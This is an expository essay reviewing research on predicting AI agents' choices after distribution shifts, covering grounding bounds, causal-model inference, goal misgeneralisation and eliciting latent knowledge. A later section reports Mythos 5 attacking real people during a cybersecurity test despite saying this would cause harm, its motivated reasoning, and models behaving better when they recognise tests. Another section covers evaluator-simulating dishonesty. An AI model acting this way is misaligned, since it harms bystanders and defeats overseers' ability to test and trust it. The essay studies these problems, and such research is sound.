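Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its world model. They define a belief as any probability that follows from this model, so the term implies nothing about how the agent works inside. An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the results of each possible decision match the actual frequencies:

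P_agent(V | do(D = d)) = P(V | do(D = d)) for every decision d

V contains all the variables, including the decision D, what the agent observes before deciding, and the agent's utility. Grounding is a plausible assumption if the agent learned by trial and error in that environment. The observer also needs to know the results of every decision, so the agent must have tried each one at least occasionally in every kind of situation.

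The agent's choices matter here only because they produce these results. If a grounded agent maximises expected utility, the results already imply what it will choose in the familiar environment. They may not settle what it will choose after a shift, so Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability:

- An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every world model that fits the record makes that decision worse than some alternative.
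- An agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

If the agent has only two options, the definitions are equivalent.

### Two world models that fit the same record

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and blood pressure is also either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which the observer can't tell apart. Each pair of outcomes below gives the result of treatment 0, then treatment 1.

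| Type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes | Outcomes with pressure fixed at 1, first model | Outcomes with pressure fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The two world models agree on the usual blood pressures and outcomes, so any record from the familiar environment fits both equally well. In that environment, an agent with either model prefers treatment 1, which has an expected utility of 0.6 compared with 0.4.

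Now the hospital starts treating people who also take a drug that fixes blood pressure at 1, and the agent knows this. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. The models differ on types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen these patients with a blood pressure of 1. Under the first model, the expected utilities are 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, so the agent should still choose treatment 1. Under the second, they are 0.8 and 0.4, so it should switch to treatment 0. A longer record from the familiar environment would not help the observer tell which model the agent has.

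### Deriving the limits

The observer can still use the record to rule out some possibilities. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already 1, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 works for half. These patients contribute 0.4 to the expected utility of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0. As far as the observer knows, each treatment could work for all of the other 60% or for none of them. The expected utility of treatment 1 is therefore between 0.4 and 1, and that of treatment 0 is between 0.2 and 0.8.

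Bellot and colleagues call the difference between two decisions' expected utilities, according to the agent's model, the preference gap. Its lowest possible values are:

- treatment 1 minus treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4
- treatment 0 minus treatment 1: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

Both limits are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Each limit is tight, meaning that some world model that fits the record reaches it. The second model in the table reaches −0.4.

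When outcomes are 0 or 1 and the agent observes nothing else about the patient, the general condition is simple. The observer can rule out decision d\* in favour of d exactly when

P(Y = 1, Z = 1 | do(d)) − P(Y = 1, Z = 1 | do(d\*)) > 1 − P(Z = 1)

Y is the outcome and Z is blood pressure. The left side is the advantage of d among patients who already have a blood pressure of 1, measured as a share of all patients. The right side is the share of patients whose blood pressure would change. In the example, the advantage is 0.2, below the share of 0.6. Shifts towards conditions that were already common are the easiest to predict. If 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 50%, the advantage would be 0.72 − 0.45 = 0.27. This is well above the 0.1 share whose blood pressure would change, so the observer could predict treatment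 1.

The limits become less informative if the agent also observes something that the shift might affect, such as the patient's pulse. Suppose half of the patients with a blood pressure of 1 have a slow pulse. This half makes up 20% of all patients, and treatment 1 works for all of them. The 60% whose blood pressure changes could all end up with a slow pulse and fail to recover, so the lower limit for slow-pulse patients is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

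### What tightens or loosens the limits

The table shows how the lowest preference gaps in the medical example depend on what the observer assumes. All rows except the last two concern the drug that fixes blood pressure at 1.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 minus treatment 0 | Treatment 0 minus treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Grounded, with no hidden common cause of blood pressure and recovery | +0.5 | −0.5 |
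| Beliefs that may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| A proxy goal that usually agrees with recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| An unexplained shift after which 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1 | −0.56 | −1 |
| A completely unknown shift | −1 | −1 |

**Known causal structure.** If nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery, the patients who already have a blood pressure of 1 are representative of the rest. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so the gap is exactly 0.5 and the agent will choose treatment 1. This assumption excludes both world models in the example. Bellot and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that there is no hidden common cause among patients who share the same value of some observed variable. This also tightens the limits, though not always to a single number. Either assumption must also hold in the agent's own model, because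 its choice depends on that model.

**Several environments.** Suppose a shift will fix both diet and blood pressure, and only 20% of patients already have the required combination. The results for the other 80% are unknown. If the agent is also grounded in a clinic that gives everyone the required diet, and 40% of the patients there have the required blood pressure, the unknown share falls to 60%. Bellot and colleagues proved that adding such an environment never makes the limits worse. The observer can also use one environment for the first decision and another for the second.

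**Approximate grounding.** The agent's beliefs may differ slightly from the true frequencies. Bellot and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.1 in total variation distance, which means that up to a tenth of the probability could be in the wrong place. They estimated the new limits by sampling possible beliefs at random. (The exact limits are slightly lower, −0.6 and −0.9, since random samples rarely include the worst case.)

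**A proxy goal.** An agent may have learned to pursue something that only resembles the utility the observer measures. For example, the medical AI might have its own measure of health. The figures in the table assume that at least 90% of recovered patients are healthy by this measure, whatever their treatment and blood pressure. Raising 90% to 100% would still leave the first limit at −0.6, because any of the other patients could also be healthy by the AI's measure. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures relate, both limits are −1.

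An agent may also ignore small differences in expected utility. If it reliably rejects a decision only when an alternative is better by more than some amount λ, the lowest gap must exceed λ instead of zero.

Some agents don't fit the framework, such as a system trained never to take actions it considers harmful, whatever their expected utility. The framework also excludes feedback loops, and the limits assume unlimited data. Bellot and colleagues don't use what agents say about themselves. An observer could ask a language model what it would do after a shift, but its answer may not match its actions.

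### Shifts of an unknown kind

In the drug example, the agent knows exactly what has changed. Suppose instead it knows only that something about what determines patients' blood pressure has changed. Bellot and colleagues proved that the observer then can't rule out any decision by the agent, however much data they have from the familiar environment.

This is because nobody has seen the same patient at both blood pressures. The agent might believe that every patient's blood pressure will switch to the other value, where treatment 0 always works and treatment 1 never does. This belief is consistent with any record and gives a preference gap of −1. The same belief with the treatments swapped gives +1. With a known drug, the patients who already had a blood pressure of 1 provided some information because their blood pressure stayed the same, but after an unknown shift there may be no such patients.

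Partial information about the new environment helps. Suppose the agent moves to a hospital with older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1, and both the agent and the observer know this figure but not the reason for it. The limits for patients with a blood pressure of 1 are then about −0.56 and −1. These limits aren't always tight, so the agent may be more predictable than the limits imply. In this case the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

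This result seems important for practical forecasts, because people often know that a new environment is different without knowing which rules have changed. But the result concerns only what follows from the record alone. An observer with other reasons to think extreme beliefs are unlikely could still make a reasonable forecast, though not a guaranteed one.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer might also want to know whether an agent believes its decisions are fair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues use definitions of fairness and harm that depend on what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances.

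They define a decision as fair to a person if that person's expected utility would have been the same had they belonged to another group. The medical example also applies here if Z is a protected attribute, such as gender, instead of blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for one in three of the patients with Z = 0. If they had belonged to the other group, it would have worked for two in three of them according to the first world model and for none according to the second. The fairness gap is therefore +1/3 in the first model and −1/3 in the second.

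Bellot and colleagues proved that the gap can be anything from −E to 1 − E, where E is the average utility of the people in question. This range always includes zero, so no record can show that an agent considers its decisions unfair. The range also always has a width of 1, so no record can show that the agent considers them even approximately fair.

They also consider direct discrimination, which compares the groups while holding every other variable fixed. The record does narrow the range in this case, but their formula implies that the range always includes zero.

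Harm is easier to infer. Its expected amount, by their definition, is the probability that a person would have recovered under a default decision but doesn't recover under the chosen one. If E₀ is the recovery rate under the default and E₁ the rate under the chosen decision, then

max(0, E₀ − E₁) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(E₀, 1 − E₁)

(The published theorem gives different limits, which conflict with its own definition. If both decisions always work, nobody is harmed, but the published lower limit is 1.)

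Among patients whose blood pressure is 1, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. A grounded agent must therefore believe that choosing treatment 0 when the default is treatment 1 harms exactly half of these patients. Among patients whose blood pressure is 0, each treatment works for one in three. The agent may believe that the treatments help the same people, in which case neither does any harm relative to the other, or that they help different people, in which case choosing either one harms a third of these patients.

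Harm is easier to infer than fairness because inferring it means comparing two decisions, and the observer has seen how often each one works for similar patients. The fairness gap depends on how members of one group would have fared had they belonged to another, which the record never shows.

### When the agent's variables differ from the observer's

All these results require the agent's world model and the observer's record to use the same variables. The two may differ on hidden causes, but both must divide blood pressure into the same values. Bellot and colleagues don't consider what happens if the variables differ, but a constructed example shows how a prediction can fail.

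Suppose that blood pressure can be low, medium or high. The observer records all three values, while the agent merges medium and high.

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| High | 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Medium or high | 80% | 0.70 | 0.65 |

A new drug gives everyone medium blood pressure. The observer knows there are no hidden common causes and predicts treatment 1, which will work for 80% of patients. The agent represents the new patients only as "medium or high", so it chooses treatment 0, which works for 40% of them, a regret of 0.4. The agent is still grounded in its own variables, because its beliefs match their frequencies perfectly, but it is not grounded in the observer's variables.

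The agent's choices before the drug arrived would have contained a warning sign only if the agent could see blood pressure. In that case, it would already have been giving treatment 0 to patients with medium blood pressure.

The limits that make no assumption about hidden causes are safer. In this example, they would have given no prediction, since only 20% of patients had medium blood pressure to begin with. If the agent is grounded in its own variables and observes nothing else, merging values of the variable that a shift fixes can never overturn a prediction based on these limits alone. The limits already allow for the worst possible results among patients whose blood pressure changes, and these include everyone with high blood pressure. But merging values of something else the agent observes before choosing can overturn a prediction. If the agent merges two values of the patient's pulse,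 the observer may make a separate prediction for each value while the agent acts on the average.

A different problem arises when the agent uses finer variables than the observer. Suppose the agent tracks LDL and HDL, while the observer records only total cholesterol. The observer derives the limits by assuming that a shift to a medium total does not affect people whose total is already medium. But a drug could keep their total the same while replacing HDL with LDL. If the agent knows this, its choice could fall outside the observer's limits.

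The agent may also lack a variable. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) studies how to mislead an audience by leaving variables out of a causal model. It shows that a smaller model that fits the data must preserve every correlation between the variables it keeps, but can contain a causal link that doesn't exist. For example, someone who had never heard of potassium could believe that Cheryl's bananas cause her migraines. A grounded agent can't be wrong in this way about its own decisions, but it can be wrong about how other variables affect one another, and a shift may make those relations matter.

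### Inferring subjective causal models from choices

Research in decision theory tries to infer an agent's causal beliefs from its preferences, even if those beliefs are false. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, consider an agent that ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if inflation is high, raise the interest rate". Suppose an observer wants to know whether a central banker believes that raising the rate to 5% would bring unemployment to 6%. The observer can ask her to compare two options:

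1. Raise the rate to 5%.
2. Raise the rate to 5% and also set unemployment at 6%.

If she believes that unemployment would be 6% anyway, the second option adds nothing, so she should be indifferent. Halpern and Piermont use such indifferences to reconstruct her whole causal model. They proved that her preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when they fit some combination of a causal model, probabilities for background conditions, and a utility for each outcome. One axiom requires that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. Another excludes causal loops. A third requires her to be certain of the causal rules, so that she is unsure only about the background conditions.

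The causal model is unique only if she is never indifferent for any other reason. If she doesn't care about the price of tea, she will be indifferent whatever price the second option sets, and her choices won't reveal how she thinks interest rates affect that price. The method also requires her to have preferences about interventions nobody could carry out, such as setting unemployment directly.

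Bellot and colleagues cite this theorem as a reason to think that a causal model can describe a consistent agent. But the theorem still assumes shared variables, because Halpern and Piermont fix the variables and their possible values in advance. Schenone's *Causality* (2018) gives different axioms under which an agent's preferences determine a unique causal graph, but it also takes the variables as given.

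*Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021), by Andrew Ellis and Heidi Christina Thysen, relaxes a different assumption. It notes that decision theorists usually take a correct or agreed model of the world for granted when they study preferences, and instead tries to identify the agent's own model, which may be wrong, from choices that vary at random. According to a review, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), Ellis and Thysen also allow for agents that control only a few of the variables that affect their utility. The review also describes an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang, in which people's stated beliefs were about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture of causal graphs than to random beliefs. This supports using causal graphs to describe people, though with a mixture of graphs rather than the single model that Halpern and Piermont require.

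An inferred model can also go out of date. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) studies how agents who were unaware of some relevant relationships revise their causal models. It cites psychological research suggesting that people keep a single causal hypothesis and change it in small steps, such as adding a cause or reversing an arrow.

Another line of work comes closer to dropping the shared variables. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) starts from an agent's preferences over actions described in words or code, and constructs the possible states and outcomes from those preferences. The states are then as subjective as the agent's probabilities and utilities. An agent can therefore respond differently to two descriptions of the same option. In *Language-based Decisions* (2021), actions are instructions such as "make the minimum wage $15". Everyone agrees that the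 wage will then be $15, but they may disagree about what else will change. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends this approach to sequences of actions, and adds a function that represents how an agent interprets a coarse description. For example, given an instruction to set total cholesterol to medium, one agent might expect a change in LDL and another a change in HDL. The observer and the agent still need a common language for describing the options, but not the same list of possible states.

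An observer could also use conditional actions to test whether an agent has merged values of a variable. In the constructed example, giving treatment 1 to patients with medium blood pressure and treatment 0 to those with high blood pressure works for 80% of the two groups combined, while the best single treatment works for 70%. An agent that separates medium from high should prefer the conditional option even if it carries a small penalty, whereas an agent that merges them has no reason to accept the penalty. The observer can test only for distinctions they have thought of, and only if the agent understands the terms used to describe the options.

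## Predicting new actions from a system's internal variables

Two world models can fit the same record of behaviour and still lead an agent to different choices after a shift, as in the example of the medical AI. An observer who can look inside the system may be able to tell which one it has. Suppose that a robot lifts some cups with one hand and others with two. In training, every heavy cup was red and every light cup was blue, so the record doesn't show whether the robot chooses by weight or by colour. The observer could proceed as follows:

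1. Write down two causal models that both fit the record. In one, weight determines the number of hands. In the other, colour does.
2. Find a situation in which they imply different actions. For a light red cup, the first model implies one hand and the second implies two.
3. Find out which variable the network uses, by swapping parts of its internal state between inputs.
4. Record a prediction for the new situation before testing it.
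5. Test predictions in several new situations. With two possible actions, a guess is right half the time, but five guesses in a row are all right only about 3% of the time.

The third step requires inputs that break the usual pairing of weight and colour. If the observer has only heavy red cups and light blue ones, swapping either variable has the same predicted effect as swapping the other. The observer could create a suitable input by combining a picture of a red cup with the force reading from a light one. But they could then run the network on that input and see how many hands it chooses, without knowing anything about its variables. Knowing the variables is more useful when there are too many situations to try, when trying them would be dangerous, or when the system might recognise a test and act differently in it.

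### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known case of two variables that coincided in training comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Agents earned their reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents usually ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, so the end of the level had been guiding them rather than the coin. They had not lost their skill at the game, because they still got past the obstacles on the way.

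Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it in two parts. The agent's policy is optimal for the intended goal under the training conditions. Under some new conditions, the policy is optimal for a different goal and very poor for the intended one. The second part distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from incompetence.

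Training is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training condition. Friedl and colleagues consider a training method that could produce any agent that is optimal in training. They prove that if the training is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges sharply from it elsewhere, the method could produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. For example, if the coin is always at the end of the level in training, an agent that heads for the end regardless of the coin collects as much reward as one that wants the coin, so the rewards don't favor either agent. The proof doesn't establish how likely this outcome is. Developers could remove the ambiguity by moving the coin in some of the training levels, but they would have to think of doing so.

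Langosco and colleagues tested the agent's behaviour by moving the coin and observing what the agent did. To predict the result, an observer would have needed to know which variable controlled the agent's movements. Finding a variable for the coin would not have been enough, because an agent can represent a coin without using that representation to choose its movements.

### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

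In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether internal variables help to predict how a language model handles unfamiliar inputs. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks:

- completing sentences like the earlier one about Juana, Kristi and the mango
- judging whether an item's price falls between two limits (PriceTag)
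- recalling facts (RAVEL)
- answering multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects (MMLU)
- following an instruction (UnlearnHP)

For each task, they took a high-level causal model from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to locate its variables. They then changed details that should make no difference, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. They chose changes that made the language model less accurate.

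Their first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the language model is still using the variable in the usual way. Suppose the model reads a sentence with names from another language and answers with the first name. The observer takes the part of the model's internal state that should stand for "first" and copies it into ten familiar sentences that the model completes correctly. The model should now give the first name in all ten. If it does so in only nine, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer to the new sentence in some other way, so the answer is more likely to be wrong. The observer can calculate the score without knowing the right answer to the new sentence.

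The second method, value probing, needs fewer runs of the model. The observer trains a classifier on familiar sentences to tell "first" from "second" using the same part of the internal state, and takes the classifier's confidence as the score. Confidence should be low if the state for a new sentence lies between the two values or far from both.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the language model's probabilities for its own output as a measure of confidence. The other trains a probe on examples of right and wrong answers, using the internal state at the last token of the prompt, whatever its causal role. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

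On familiar inputs, the probe scored 0.955 on prices and 0.940 on following an instruction, compared with 0.907 and 0.919 for counterfactual simulation. Confidence also scored slightly higher than counterfactual simulation on the multiple-choice questions, 0.810 to 0.785. Causal variables had an advantage mainly after a shift. The table shows six of the ten shifts and uses the best of four versions of the confidence score.

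| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Names, another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Facts, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
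| Multiple choice, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Instruction, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten shifts, and its average score was 13.84% better than that of earlier methods. This is good evidence that a variable the network uses predicts new cases better than one that only correlates with correct answers in familiar cases.

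After a shift, value probing scored between 0.611 and 0.870, generally worse than counterfactual simulation. Counterfactual simulation needed a rule for extracting the answer from the model's text to do well on the price and instruction tasks. With only the first few output tokens, it scored 0.624 on the new currency format and 0.655 on the reworded instruction, and confidence scored higher on both. Its advantage on multiple-choice questions was small, probably because questions about law and algebra share little except their format, so the high-level model leaves out most of the computation needed to answer them. Huang and colleagues relied on people to propose the high-level models and on linear maps to locate the variables.

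Both methods predict whether the model's answer will be right, but not which wrong answer it will give. An observer of the robot wants to know more than that. The shifts were also fairly mild, since the task stayed the same.

Alignment maps with higher interchange-intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions of correctness, but this stopped holding as the accuracy approached 1. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the network computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They suggest that if two maps have similar interchange-intervention accuracy, an observer might prefer the one that predicts correctness better.

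Later work supports the general approach but leaves gaps in the explanation. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that language models generalise better between two formats of arithmetic problem when both formats engage the same internal units. The method doesn't identify what those units compute, and no theory yet predicts when the relationship should fail. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) measures the smallest internal change that alters the meaning of an answer. In tests on three models and five question sets, this measure helped predict which answers were correct. But *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that causal methods that require training can overfit, and that earlier studies of grammar had not tested their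 findings enough on unfamiliar data.

### What a model says and what guides its actions

A system may be able to draw a distinction but not act on it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's language model Mythos 5 when it tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases were off. Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, examined whether better information would have stopped the model.

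During long tasks, the model works from summaries of its earlier progress. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before a key step in the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools, so it could do no harm, or asked it directly about the target.

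With about four facts added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. With all 16 added, it still attacked in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 runs. The facts changed the model's answers but not its actions, so an observer who relied on those answers would have wrongly predicted that the facts alone would stop it.

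There are several possible explanations. The model may not work out whether the person is real unless someone asks. It may work this out without the conclusion affecting its next action. Or it may reach the opposite conclusion while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues have some evidence for the last of these. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the target was simulated, and every clearly invalid reason they found, from any model, favoured that same conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from a tendency to favour completing the task. But many attacks involved no such reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems.

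Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the models' answers and written reasoning, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either. Interchange interventions could help distinguish between the explanations. An observer would find the activations that represent "this person is real" when the model answers a question, check whether they have the same value during the task, and set them to that value to see whether the model stops.

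Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, which showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. When the models were asked only whether the person was real, just three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

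A larger experiment with 100 other simulated scenarios had the same complication. Mythos 5 carried the attack through to its final stage in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its figure is also hard to interpret. The newer models might therefore have behaved better because they cared about harm or because they noticed the tests. These two variables are like the coin and the end of the level, because a model guided by either would behave well in a test that it recognises. More tests of the same kind would not show which one is responsible, so evidence about internal variables would be especially useful.

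Even a correct report about an internal variable may not depend on that variable. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied language models that report on their own internal signals. Ordinary training led to "causal bypass", in which the report relies on something correlated with the signal but causally unrelated to it. Tang and colleagues then altered the signals, which breaks the correlation as moving the coin does, and trained the models to report the altered values. This training made the reports more accurate, particularly on data unlike the training data.

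### Translating a system's variables into human terms

If a system honestly reported what it believes, people would have less need to search for its variables. Training a system to do this is difficult because developers can reward only answers they can check. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues called this problem eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking the questions.

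Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that labels code as correct or incorrect, while an engineer checks its labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the AI can score perfectly either by saying whether the code is correct or by saying whether the engineer would think so. The two policies differ only when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is when people most need the AI's help.

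They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one that the agent considers most probable. Their main results are as follows:

- If an agent's observations are enough to determine the answer, and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers who could always recognise the truth could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding it.
- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training will give the evaluator's answer in those cases, even when it believes something else.
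- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

The third result, the impossibility theorem, follows from the result about ambiguous goals. "Correct" and "correct according to the engineer" coincide throughout training but differ elsewhere.

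The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that honest agents are impossible or even unlikely. A training method might favour honesty for reasons unrelated to the rewards, for example if honest answers were easier to learn. Better tools might also let the evaluator avoid mistakes in all the situations that matter. The theorem covers only training methods that depend on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine its internal state. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback, but don't offer a solution.

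The same ambiguity can arise when an observer looks inside the system. If they use the engineer's labels to search for a variable that stands for "this code is correct", they may find one that stands for "the engineer would call this code correct". To tell the two apart, somebody else could plant subtle flaws without telling the engineer. That person would know the truth in cases where the engineer was wrong, and interchange interventions could then show which variable controls the AI's answers. This test would be convincing only if the planted flaws resembled the ones that nobody can find.

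The proofs also assume, for simplicity, that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes and that the questions are only about the values of variables. The first two results inherit the restrictions of Richens and Everitt's theorem, such as its limit to unmediated tasks. The most important assumption for translation is that the agent and its developers use the same variables.

Some variables are easy to translate into others. A system that tracks a card's digit and whether the card is grue can still work out whether the ink is green. Translation is harder when a system merges values. The medical agent described earlier treats medium and high blood pressure as one value, so it has no belief about which of the two a patient has. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's world model.

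An observer can still predict such an agent's choices by using the agent's own coarser variable, even if no ordinary word fits it. But translating that variable carelessly into ordinary words can make the prediction wrong. Suppose the observer labels the merged value "high" because most patients who have it have high blood pressure. When the new drug gives everyone medium blood pressure, the observer will expect the agent to treat these patients differently, but the agent will keep giving them treatment 0.
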